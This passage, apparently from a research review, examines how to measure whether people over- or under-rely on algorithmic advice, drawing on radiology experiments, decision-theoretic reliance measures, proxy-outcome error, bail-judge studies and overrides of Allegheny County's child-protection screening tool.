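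Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but people without AI were already very reluctant to say yes, with a c of about 1.16. The recommendations lowered c by between 0.19 and 0.34, which moved it closer to neutral. The shift also does not show over-reliance, since someone can say yes more often without following the AI more often.

Some experiments with medical images report results for right and wrong advice separately, which helps to distinguish more caution from better judgement. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

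| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the most experienced radiologists had only been more cautious, they would probably have done worse than the others when the suggestion was right. They did not, which suggests better judgement. But the radiologists did not rate the mammograms before seeing the suggestions, so the table cannot show whether the most experienced were better at assessing the advice or at reading mammograms. The first ten suggestions were also all correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

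*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a similar pattern in a radiography experiment. Correct feedback raised students' accuracy by 13.0 percentage points, about the same as the 13.4-point gain across all participants. Wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points, twice the 4.8-point loss across all participants. This pattern again looks like a difference in judgement.

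Results for wrong advice alone are harder to interpret. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. On its own, the very experienced readers' result is equally consistent with recognising the markings as false and with ignoring the AI altogether.

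### How following limits accuracy

Schoeffer and colleagues calculate what accuracy is possible for someone who follows a given share of a tool's advice. In yes/no decisions, each correct override adds one to the tool's number of correct decisions, and each wrong override subtracts one. Before the course, the person in the training example made 12 of each, so they matched the tool's 60 correct decisions. Afterwards, they made 20 correct overrides and 21 wrong ones, which left them with 59 correct decisions.

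The number of overrides also sets the best and worst possible results. With 24 overrides, the person could have made as many as 84 correct decisions, if every override had corrected a mistake, or as few as 36. With 41 overrides, the range widens to between 19 and 99. Becoming more cautious made a much better result possible, but the person would have needed more discernment to achieve it.

A person who cannot tell right advice from wrong will, on average, have this accuracy:

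- expected accuracy = following rate × tool's accuracy + (1 − following rate) × (1 − tool's accuracy)

If the tool is right more than half the time, people's accuracy rises as they follow more of its advice. An explanation or a training course can therefore improve accuracy just by making people more compliant. The course cut the rate at which advice was followed from 76% to 59%. For someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad, that drop would mean about 3.4 fewer correct decisions in 100. The trained person made only one fewer, which is another sign of slightly better judgement.

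The more accurate a tool is, the less often cautious people can override it and still outperform it. Schoeffer and colleagues show that, to outperform a tool, people must follow a share of its advice greater than twice its accuracy minus 100%. That means following more than 20% of the advice from a tool that is right 60% of the time, and more than 80% from one that is right 90% of the time. Someone who overrides a quarter of the second tool's recommendations will therefore do worse than the tool, however well they choose which ones to override.

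They also propose a score, Q, which places a person's accuracy between the worst (0) and best (1) possible given how often they follow the tool's advice. In the training example, Q is 0.50 both before and after training, which suggests that judgement did not change. But Q can reflect caution as well as discernment. When people follow advice more often than the tool is right, Q is the share of their overrides that are correct. When they follow it somewhat less often than the tool is right, Q is the share of wrong advice they reject, which extra caution alone will raise.

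Q is also less comparable between studies than Schoeffer and colleagues suggest. It depends on the tool's accuracy, although they state that it does not. Someone who overrides a few recommendations at random will score about 0.40 with a tool that is right 60% of the time and about 0.10 with one that is right 90% of the time.

This affects Schoeffer and colleagues' reanalysis of earlier experiments. In one by Liu, Lai and Tan, Q was 0.29 with static explanations and 0.22 with interactive ones. In another, on explanations and fairness, it was between 0.50 and 0.53. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that differences in the tasks or participants may explain the gap. But part of it comes from the tools, because random overrides would have given a Q of about 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.43 in the second. Liu, Lai and Tan's participants did lack discernment, though. With static explanations,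 they followed about 85% of right advice and 87% of wrong advice.

### Two ways to lose value

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman (2024) assess separately whether people follow a tool at the right overall rate and whether they follow it in the right cases. They do this to resolve a contradiction. When a person with a tool does worse than the tool alone, researchers may infer that the person under-relied on it. But if they count the errors, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance.

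A person's decisions can be compared with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how often the tool is right in each kind of case. Suppose the 100 disagreements in the training example fall into two recognisable groups. In 50 cases the records are complete, and the tool is right 40 times. In the other 50 the records are patchy, and it is right 20 times. The ideal decision-maker follows the tool when the records are complete, rejects it when they are patchy, and makes 70 correct decisions. Guo and colleagues call this result the rational benchmark. The rational baseline is the number of correct decisions from always following the tool or from never following it, whichever is higher. Here it is 60.

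They then calculate the best result possible for someone who follows the tool's advice exactly as often as the real person does. Before the course, the person followed it 76 times. An ideal decision-maker who also followed it 76 times would do so in all 50 cases with complete records and in 26 of the others, and would make 64.8 correct decisions on average.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 70 | 70 |
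| Best result at the person's rate of following | 64.8 | 68.2 |
| Person's result | 60 | 59 |
| Reliance loss (first row − second row) | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Discrimination loss (second row − third row) | 4.8 | 9.2 |

To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline. Here that gap is ten decisions. Reliance loss falls from 52% of the gap to 18%, because the person now follows advice at a rate closer to the ideal 50%. Discrimination loss rises from 48% to 92%.

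That rise does not mean the person became a worse judge of advice, since d′ also rose slightly. Someone who overrides the tool 41 times has more to gain from choosing the right cases, and more to lose from choosing the wrong ones, than someone who overrides it 24 times. Discrimination loss measures how much the person would gain from better judgement, so it is useful for planning a course but can mislead when evaluating one.

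Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suggested that explanations had failed to help because they encouraged over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would not have helped much.

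In an experiment on predicting rearrest, asking people for an initial answer reduced reliance loss but slightly increased discrimination loss. In the third experiment, which used hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from the human answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that this design was poorly suited to testing whether people and an AI do better together. Still, telling participants the AI's accuracy left a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of important words.

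The tool's design can affect how well people choose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a less accurate AI can lead to better human decisions than a more accurate one if the less accurate AI's confidence scores are a better guide to its mistakes. Researchers who want to know what a course taught people should therefore keep the tool and its display the same before and after the course.

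### How much weight to give a probability

When a tool gives a probability instead of a yes or no, researchers can compare a person's revised estimate with the one that Bayes' rule requires:

- revised odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the tool's output is if the patient has the disease than if they don't, given what the doctor already knows. Suppose a radiologist thinks pneumonia is as likely as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. If the ratio is 4, the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. But the tool's output may be based on the same shadow on the X-ray that the radiologist has already noticed. The ratio might then be only 1.5, and the correct probability 60%.

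Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied how professional radiologists combine their own information with an AI's predictions. As *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises the results, the predictions did not improve performance on average, because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and ignored the overlap between its evidence and their own. Training them only to give the AI more weight would address the first mistake but could make the second worse.

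*Learning from an Unknown DGP* also found that people gave too little weight to AI advice presented as a qualitative recommendation. It describes another experiment, by Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2025), in which AI helped less able participants most. Among people of equal ability, the benefit depended on how accurately they judged their own ability. Discernment may therefore require people to know their own weaknesses as well as the tool's.

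### Reasonable bets that turn out badly

Counting errors by their outcomes can be unfair to decision-makers. The ideal decision-maker in the example above follows ten wrong recommendations and rejects 20 right ones, which gives an over-reliance rate of 25% and an under-reliance rate of 33%. Nobody with the same information could make more correct decisions. Yet the untrained person, whose under-reliance rate was 20%, would look better on that measure.

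Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld distinguish "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether following it offered the better expected result. Guo and colleagues' framework measures strategy-graded reliance. The distinction matters most when someone reviews an individual decision. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, radiologists who already know the outcome may underestimate how hard the original diagnosis was. A supervisor who knows that a patient had cancer may likewise judge a reasonable decision to accept an AI's all-clear as careless.

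The main reply is that outcomes are still a fair way to compare groups. If researchers randomly assign people to training and give everyone the same cases, both groups face the same unlucky cases, so hindsight cannot explain a difference in their results. Outcomes also matter because they determine who is harmed. The objection is only a reason not to treat zero errors as the target.

Strategy-graded measures also have a hindsight problem, because someone has to estimate what an ideal decision-maker would have known. If every case is a different piece of text, there are no repeated cases to show how often the tool is right. For such cases, Guo and colleagues treat the observed outcomes as the true probabilities in their main calculations, which in effect lets the ideal decision-maker see the answers. They call this an upper bound and report that their conclusions hold under a more conservative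 method that groups similar cases.

The estimate can also be too low if people know things that the data leave out. A hotline screener may reject a risk score because of something in the caller's voice, and a benchmark built from county records would count the rejection as a poor decision even if it was a good one.

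## If a tool predicts a stand-in for the real goal, what does a disagreement show?

As the first section noted, a person who overrides the tool can judge the danger to a child correctly and be wrong only about the recorded event that the tool predicts. *Under-reliance or misalignment?* by Guerdan and colleagues explains why standard measures may count such an override as under-reliance. It also explains how the same gap between the real goal and the recorded event can make accepted advice look right when it was wrong.

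### Outcome, proxy and decision

The argument uses three quantities, each of which is either yes or no:

- Y* is the outcome of interest, such as serious abuse or neglect. Nobody observes it directly.
- Y is the proxy outcome, the recorded event that the tool predicts instead, such as placement in foster care within two years.
- D is the human decision, such as whether to investigate.

Guerdan and colleagues call the gap between Y* and Y "outcome measurement error". They draw three circles, one for each quantity, containing the cases where the answer is yes. The circles overlap to form seven regions, and an eighth group of cases lies outside them.

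The diagram leaves out the tool's advice, and we can't count reliance errors without it. The simplest way to add it is to imagine a tool that predicts the proxy perfectly, and so recommends investigating exactly the children who will enter foster care.

| Serious harm (Y*) | Foster care (Y), and so the tool's advice | Investigation (D) | Verdict using the proxy | Verdict using the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
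| Yes | Yes | Yes | Appropriate reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Yes | Yes | No | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Yes | No | Yes | Under-reliance | Correct override |
| Yes | No | No | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| No | Yes | Yes | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| No | Yes | No | Under-reliance | Correct override |
| No | No | Yes | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| No | No | No | Appropriate reliance | Appropriate reliance |

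The two verdicts differ in half of the rows. This tool is never wrong about the proxy, so every disagreement with it counts as under-reliance, and over-reliance cannot appear.

Real tools also mispredict the proxy, so a screener can be wrongly judged to have over-relied on the tool. Suppose a tool recommends an investigation, the screener agrees, and the child never enters foster care. Judged by the proxy, the screener accepted wrong advice. But if the child was in serious danger, the advice was good and the screener was right to take it.

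An imperfect proxy doesn't by itself mean that people should ignore a tool. When a screener overlooks a child who is in danger and will enter care, the tool is right about both the danger and the entry into care. Guerdan and colleagues suggest encouraging people to trust it in such cases. But nobody can tell which row a case belongs to without knowing Y*.

### Where the gap comes from

A proxy has poor construct validity if it does not capture what it is supposed to represent. For example, a loan officer may want to know whether an applicant is creditworthy, while the tool predicts default. If the officer lends despite a high-risk score and a natural disaster then ruins the borrower, the default makes the officer's decision look like under-reliance, even if the borrower was as responsible as the officer thought. But a bank that only wants its money back may care about default itself, so whether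 a proxy is valid depends on whose goal it is meant to represent.

The same problem can arise when the answer key consists of expert opinions. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm that predicts radiologists' in-the-moment diagnoses when its designers want the radiologists' reflective judgements. A radiologist who overrode that algorithm after careful thought could be marked wrong for disagreeing with a hastier colleague.

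Past decisions can also change the outcome, which Guerdan and colleagues call an intervention effect. Suppose a screener investigates a high-risk family, the family gets support, and the child stays safely at home. The records show a family with many risk factors and no foster placement, so a tool trained on them will learn to score similar families low. If a screener later overrides that low score and again prevents abuse, the override counts as under-reliance because no placement followed, so screeners' overrides look worse when they prevent more harm.

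The screener wants to know what will happen to the child with and without an investigation, while the tool estimates what happened to similar children under the decisions earlier screeners made.

Selective labels are a separate problem, which arises when a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A court can find out whether a defendant would be arrested again before trial only by releasing them. Researchers can therefore check a judge's decision to release someone despite a high-risk score, but not a decision to jail someone despite a low-risk score.

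We cannot assume that jailed defendants, if released, would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded details. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, explains that if judges also respond to things the records leave out, the people they jail differ from the people they release, even when their records are identical.

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) add selection bias and confounding to the list, making five sources. Selection bias arises when past decisions leave some kinds of people over- or under-represented in the outcome data. Confounding arises when an unrecorded fact, such as something a caller told the hotline, influenced both the decision and the outcome.

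Most laboratory tasks avoid all of these problems except poor construct validity. A hotel review is genuine or fake whatever a participant decides, so the decision cannot change or hide the answer. That makes laboratory error rates easier to interpret but harder to apply to a hotline or a court. *Ground(less) Truth* reviews 72 experiments. In 66 of them, researchers treated the proxy and the goal as the same thing, gave the person and the tool the same information, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes. The review found no experiment that separated justified scepticism about a misaligned tool from algorithm aversion.

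### One hundred overrides

Suppose child protection workers intervene in 100 cases that a tool scored low. The proxy event follows in ten of them, so an evaluator counts the other 90 as under-reliance. A fuller record, which includes hospital visits and later reports, shows that the harm the workers cared about occurred in those ten cases and in 30 of the other 90.

| What the records show | Cases | Verdict using the proxy | Verdict using the fuller record |
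|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy event and harm | 10 | Correct override | Correct override |
| Harm but no proxy event | 30 | Under-reliance | Correct override |
| Neither | 60 | Under-reliance | Mistaken override, unless the intervention prevented harm |

At most 60 of the overrides were mistaken, not 90. The true number may be lower, because some of those 60 children may have been safe only because someone intervened. If intervention kept 15 of them safe, 45 overrides were mistaken.

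The figure of 60 is a maximum only if the 40 cases of harm are genuine and the intervention did not cause them. Families under supervision are also watched more closely, which can inflate the harm recorded. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, found a similar pattern in data on a care programme for high-risk patients, where medical cost served as a proxy for medical need. Among patients who did not need care, cost wrongly indicated need in 37% overall and in 64% of those enrolled in the programme. Among patients who did need care, cost failed to show it in 38% overall and in 13% of those enrolled. Closer supervision, which raises costs, would explain both differences.

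The fuller record only partly supports the workers, since more than half of their overrides may still have been unnecessary. But an intervention can be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary. If children in these cases had a 40% chance of serious harm, many people would want someone to check on all of them.

Now suppose that the workers follow the tool in 900 other low-scored cases and do not intervene. The proxy event later occurs in 15 of these, which count as over-reliance, and the other 885 count as appropriate reliance. The fuller record shows that a child was harmed in 60 of the 900 cases, including those 15. The other 45 cases of harm were counted as appropriate reliance because the proxy event did not occur.

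| | Using the proxy | Using the fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance, out of 100 overrides | 90 | At most 60 |
| Over-reliance, out of 900 acceptances | 15 | At least 60 |

The second figure for over-reliance is a minimum because harm in a family that nobody visits may never be recorded. An organisation looking only at the proxy would conclude that its staff hardly ever accept bad advice and should override the tool less, even though the fuller record shows that accepting bad advice is a serious problem.

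The distortion goes the other way when the tool gives a high score. A proxy that captures only part of the harm makes inaction look right too often, whether the tool recommended it or the worker chose it. It therefore overstates over-reliance among workers who accept a high score and understates under-reliance among those who reject one.

The 45 hidden errors are also harder to find than the 30 misjudged overrides. A manager may ask why someone overrode the tool, but has little reason to reopen a case where the worker and the tool agreed and the file shows nothing bad. Guerdan and colleagues suspect that people may stop scrutinising a tool whose target differs from their own and just follow it, which would make such errors more common. They pose this as a question for research.

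### Disputing the prediction or what is predicted

Guerdan and colleagues divide the building of a tool into two steps. Developers first decide how to estimate the outcome of interest from the data they have, and then train a model to predict that estimate for new cases:

- measurement: estimate of Y* = F_m(recorded facts, unrecorded facts, past decisions, proxy outcomes)
- prediction: tool's output = F_p(recorded facts)

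F_m and F_p are the rules used at the measurement and prediction steps. The measurement rule is often just to treat a single proxy as if it were Y*. Developers can test F_p by comparing the tool's predictions with recorded outcomes that were not used to build the tool. They cannot test F_m in the same way, because nobody has a record of Y*.

Two screeners might both reject a low score for different reasons. One has learned from the caller that a violent relative has just moved back in, and thinks the tool greatly underestimates the chance of a foster placement. The other agrees that a placement is unlikely but fears that the child will be hurt this week, and so objects to the choice of placement as the outcome to predict.

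Foster placements are a reasonable test of the first screener's claim, at least if the investigation did not change the outcome, but they don't test the second screener's claim. Better data could persuade the first screener, but even a perfect forecast of placements would not persuade the second. *Ground(less) Truth* recommends a similar thought experiment, the "Oracle Test" of Chouldechova and colleagues, in which people consider what concerns would remain if a tool could predict its proxy perfectly.

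An organisation that confuses the two kinds of dispute, and sees only a high rate of under-reliance, may pressure or train its staff to follow the tool when it should change what the tool predicts.

Some disputes fit neither description well. Guerdan and colleagues mention judges who release young defendants despite high risk scores because they consider young people less culpable. The researchers treat culpability as part of the "risk to society" that judges have in mind. But a judge could accept that a teenager is likely to be arrested again and still think jail would be unjust. No record of later events could show that this judge was wrong.

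Reading the reasons people give can show what they are disputing. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, uses judges' written justifications to trace puzzling cases to three causes: errors on the forms, crimes in other counties that were missing from the database, and details that only the judge had. In one case, the judge knew that the defendant had been in custody elsewhere. All three causes are faults in the data, not disagreements about the goal. Someone can also check reasons like these against other records, which is much harder when a judge cites a general impression.

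### Can misalignment excuse any override?

Anyone whose override turns out badly could claim that they were pursuing a goal the records do not capture. If evaluators always accepted this defence, they could never count an override as a mistake, so they could not measure under-reliance.

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) works out when researchers can reject such a defence. Rambachan studies judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial, and proves in a more detailed 2022 working paper that the worry is justified unless researchers make two kinds of assumption.

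Researchers need two assumptions to show that a judge misjudged risk. The first limits the judge's goals. If every recorded fact about a defendant may affect how much the judge minds each kind of error, almost any pattern of decisions makes sense for some set of goals. Researchers must therefore name some facts that may influence the judge's estimate of risk but not the judge's goals. The second assumption limits how jailed defendants might have behaved if released. If they might have behaved in any way at all, the judge may have had perfect private information about each of them.

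With both limits in place, researchers can compare defendants who are alike in every respect that may affect the judge's goals. Within such a group, they divide people by the remaining facts, such as their criminal records. A judge who predicts accurately must satisfy this condition:

- highest rate of missed court dates in any released subgroup ≤ lowest upper limit on that rate in any jailed subgroup

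The upper limits can come from comparing judges. Suppose a strict judge sees 100 young defendants with clean records, releases 70 and jails 30. Seven of the 70 miss court. A more lenient judge, assigned 100 comparable defendants at random, releases 90, and nine of them miss court. Even if the other ten would all have missed court, the total would be 19. The same limit applies to the strict judge's 100 defendants. Seven of those released missed court, so at most 12 of the 30 jailed, or 40%, would have done so. Without the second judge's results, that share could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

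Suppose the strict judge also releases some young defendants who have missed court before, and 55% of them miss it again. The judge has jailed other young defendants, at most 40% of whom would have missed court. A special concern for the young cannot explain this, because both groups are young. Private information cannot explain it either, since it should have led the judge to release the safer defendants. The judge would have done better by jailing more of the higher-risk group and releasing more of the lower-risk group.

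Rambachan applied this test to the 25 New York City judges with the most cases. At least 20% of them failed it, even when the test allowed their goals to vary with a defendant's race and age, or with race and the seriousness of the charge. The result was similar when the outcome included re-arrest as well as missed court dates.

The objection therefore does not hold in general, but the answer to it has limits. A judge may fail the test because of a legitimate goal that the researchers ruled out. The test also evaluates a pattern of decisions, so a judge who fails it may still have been right about a particular defendant.

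The assumption about goals is easiest to defend where the law defines the goal, as in New York City, where judges making pretrial decisions are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court. Even there, a judge who pursues a forbidden goal breaks the rules but may still judge the risk correctly. In child protection, screeners can legitimately consider so many things that it is hard to name a fact that should affect only their predictions.

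*Revealed Information* (2024) offers a method for cases where researchers know only how often a judge grants bail. The method identifies which combinations of goals and prior beliefs are compatible with the judge having some information about risk. The result would show what someone defending the judge has to believe, but it would not prove that the judge was wrong.

### Checking with other outcomes and other experts

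Child protection agencies record many events besides foster placement, including confirmed allegations, new referrals and hospital admissions. For each of these outcomes, an evaluator can compare low-scored cases where workers overrode the tool with those where they followed it. If the overridden cases are worse on outcomes the tool was not trained to predict, the workers may have been responding to real danger. If they look no worse on any of them, the claim of misalignment becomes less convincing, although successful interventions could also produce that result.

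*Ground(less) Truth* recommends a similar check on the tool itself, which it calls outcome cross-validation. Researchers train a model on one proxy and test how well it predicts several others. If it predicts them all well, that suggests the chosen proxy is a reasonable stand-in for the real goal.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges with an algorithm on several outcomes. In the researchers' simulation, the algorithm's choices reduced every category of crime, including violent crime. The algorithm therefore did not appear better at preventing crime only because the judges were concentrating on violent crime.

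Using several outcomes is better than using one only if they don't all share the same flaw. An agency usually has to investigate before it can confirm an allegation or remove a child, so both will be more common after an override that leads to an investigation, whether or not the override was wise. Hospital admissions are a better check because they don't depend on an investigation. Arrests for violent and non-violent crimes may also share a flaw, since both may reflect where the police patrol.

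Agreement among experts can provide another check. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova proposed treating the experts' decision as the correct answer where experts would be expected to agree, and using the recorded proxy elsewhere. They tested the resulting model on outcomes they had kept out of its training. An organisation could apply the same idea to overrides by asking several screeners to judge a case without seeing the score. If they all decide to investigate, the original override seems less likely to have been one person's whim.

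Experts who agree can still share a mistake. Using their decisions as the standard for correct answers assumes that they are right, which an evaluation of reliance is supposed to test. Expert agreement is therefore much stronger evidence when other outcomes support it.

### Correcting the record

If researchers know how often a proxy is wrong, they can correct for its errors. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* does this separately for cases with and without an intervention, because the error rates may differ. For each group, the relationship is:

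- proxy rate = (1 − β) × true rate + α × (1 − true rate)

Here α is how often the proxy event is recorded when the real outcome did not occur, and β is how often it is missing when the real outcome did occur. Rearranging gives:

- true rate = (proxy rate − α) ÷ (1 − α − β)

In the 100 overrides, the proxy rate was 10%. If the proxy never gives a false alarm but misses three-quarters of the harm, the true rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.25, or 40%, which matches the fuller record. But this estimate depends heavily on β. The true rate would be 20% if the proxy misses half of the harm, and 100% if it misses nine-tenths.

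When the error rates are unknown, researchers can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how large they would have to be to change the conclusion. Most of the 100 overrides could have been correct only if the proxy missed harm in at least 41 of the 90 cases it classed as under-reliance. Someone who knows the local records may be able to judge whether that is plausible.

Researchers can also estimate the error rates from what Guerdan and colleagues call anchors, such as a type of case known to have no risk, a type certain to have the outcome, or a reliable figure for how common the outcome is overall. In a simulation where the true outcomes were known, an uncorrected model was right 47% to 56% of the time. The fully corrected model was right about 73% to 75% of the time with the true error rates, and about 65% to 69% with estimated ones. A model trained directly on the true outcomes was right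 77% of the time.

A wrong anchor can spoil the correction. Using data from a health insurance experiment, the researchers tried assuming that at least one kind of person was certain to develop the condition they were predicting. The highest risk in the data was actually about 85%, and the resulting estimates were poor. In a real application, the outcome of interest is unobserved, so researchers could not detect this mistake from the data.

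The method also assumes that no unrecorded fact influenced both the past decisions and the outcomes. This assumption is a particular problem when studying overrides, because people often justify them by citing facts the tool lacks. Random assignment of cases avoids this problem, which is why bail studies use it so often. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used quasi-experimental methods to assess overrides directly and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

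*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) uses a mathematical model with two agents, one better informed than the other, and a tester who sees only the results of the choices actually made. No test can identify the better-informed agent if the two decide one after the other. If they decide at the same time, a test can, but only by giving the decision-maker a reason to make worse decisions.

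To avoid this problem, the paper proposes asking both agents to forecast what will follow from the action actually taken. A screener who overrides a low score could record how likely the investigation is to find serious harm, and the evaluator could compare that forecast with the tool's forecast of the same event. The tool would have to predict what investigations find, which a model of foster placements does not do.

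## What do overrides in child protection and the courts show?

Staff in Allegheny County often override the screening tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that between August 2016 and December 2017, staff investigated only 66% of the reports that the software labelled "mandatory screen-in", although they needed a supervisor's approval to reject the label. The figure does not show how many of the other 34% were rejected by mistake. To find out, researchers have used a software fault, a randomised trial, hospital records and transcripts of caseworkers' meetings. Others have studied whether judges make mistakes when they override algorithms.

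### How Allegheny's staff use the score

The tool can affect screening decisions for only some reports. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse as the state defines it. Screeners decide whether to investigate the other reports, which mostly allege neglect and make up about 85% of the total.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) adds detail to the routine described in the first section. The score shown to the screener is the highest among the children in the household. The screener recommends a decision and a supervisor makes it. The investigators who visit the home do not see the score. At least before the tool was introduced, screeners did not find out what happened to the families afterwards, so they could not learn from experience which decisions had been right.

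The tool has also changed. Its first version predicted both removal from home and a new report to the hotline. It showed whichever score was higher, but the mandatory label depended only on the removal score.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. Many overrides were based on facts the tool did not have. In one case, staff thought a score was high because it counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they investigated despite a low score because a relative they were worried about was visiting. They also discounted high scores when separated parents had repeatedly reported each other, because each report can raise the score. Several staff said their job was to judge whether a child was safe now, and that the chance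 of removal within two years had little relevance to that judgment.

Staff based other overrides on guesses about how the model worked. The county had told them little about it, for fear that they would manipulate its inputs. They tried to work it out by betting on scores before seeing them and by rerunning a report with one relative left out. Their theories were often right, but some staff believed that adding people to a report always raised the score. Adding parents or alleged perpetrators does raise it, but adding children lowers it. A screener who dismisses a score as inflated by a large family may therefore be wrong about why it is high.

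Staff could also accept a tool's advice for reasons that had little to do with the advice itself. The pressure to follow the tool, mentioned in the first section, came partly from monthly meetings where an internal team reviewed the override rate. Some staff said they had accepted high-risk labels against their own judgement to avoid overriding too often. Staff's accounts of their own reliance may also be unreliable. One screener claimed that a score had never changed a recommendation, but switched to recommending an investigation because of the score while the researchers were watching.

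Kawakami and colleagues did not check any of these decisions against what happened to the children. The interviews show that some overrides had sensible reasons, but not how often those reasons were correct.

### Decisions made with faulty scores

For more than two years, a software fault gave screeners some wrong scores. Database queries returned zeros for some families that had records, so the tool calculated their scores from incomplete information. Most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues later obtained the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what staff had done up to the end of 2017.

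| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports shown with the mandatory label | 66% |
| Reports shown with the label by mistake | 57% |
| Reports shown with a score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other reports shown with a score of 11–15 | About 30% |

Screeners compensated well for scores that were too low. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for the family more than half the time if the score should have been higher, and 15% of the time otherwise. Investigators did not see the scores, so this is fairly independent evidence that the screeners had picked out families who needed help.

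They did less well with scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as reports with correct ones. At the top, they accepted the mistaken label 57% of the time. This is their over-reliance rate if the corrected score is treated as the right answer, though many of these families may have needed a visit anyway.

The corrected score is also only a prediction, so a screener who departed from a faulty score was not necessarily right about the child. No one recorded what screeners would have decided before they saw the score. A screener who ignored the tool and read the file would also have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low, because the correct records were still available. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to these records, and years of practice without a score, helped staff compensate.

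Staff paid some attention to the tool. Among reports whose corrected score warranted the label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool's launch to 71% afterwards, while the rate for all reports stayed at about 45%. But they investigated such reports at much the same rate whatever score appeared on the screen, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the score. The episode is good evidence that screeners did not follow the tool blindly, but weaker evidence that they can recognise bad advice.

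Staff hired after the launch had no practice deciding without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared 76 screeners who handled about 28,700 reports between December 2016 and December 2019. Eleven were senior staff hired before the launch, 16 were regular staff hired after it, and 49 were temporary.

The senior staff investigated more often than the less experienced staff at the same score, even after the researchers adjusted for the details of each report. The less experienced staff followed the score more closely. This could mean that they over-relied on the tool or that the senior staff under-relied on it. If the less experienced staff had over-relied on it, they should have coped worse with the faulty scores. Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that they did, but with only 27 regular screeners, the study could easily have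 missed a difference. The researchers say they cannot judge which group made better decisions, because they had no good record of maltreatment.

### Racial disparities

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 Allegheny reports from 2010 to 2019 in which staff could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool's launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child than one that involved only White children. After the launch, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same risk score and similar details, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch and narrowed by 3.1 points.

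The gap shrank most among reports with scores of 18 to 20, falling by 6 points, or about two-thirds. Most of these reports carry the high-risk label, so making overrides harder seems to have made decisions more equal. Differences between individual screeners also shrank.

Decisions can become more equal but worse overall, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also counted two kinds of apparent mistake as shares of all reports in each group.

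| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation, but a child was removed within six months | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigation, but no child was removed within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigation, but no allegation was confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

All three fell for both groups. More caution would have reduced missed removals but increased unnecessary investigations, so the fall in both suggests better selection of which reports to investigate. The drop in missed removals came from high-scoring reports, which suggests that staff relying on their own judgement had wrongly dismissed some of these families.

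The comparison sets one period against another, and other things may have changed between them. Unnecessary investigations can be checked against the abuse reports that the county must always investigate, where they became more common. Missed removals can't be checked this way. The overall screening gap also widened again in later years, although the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted. The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, but in the analysis with a control group this was significant only at the 10% level.

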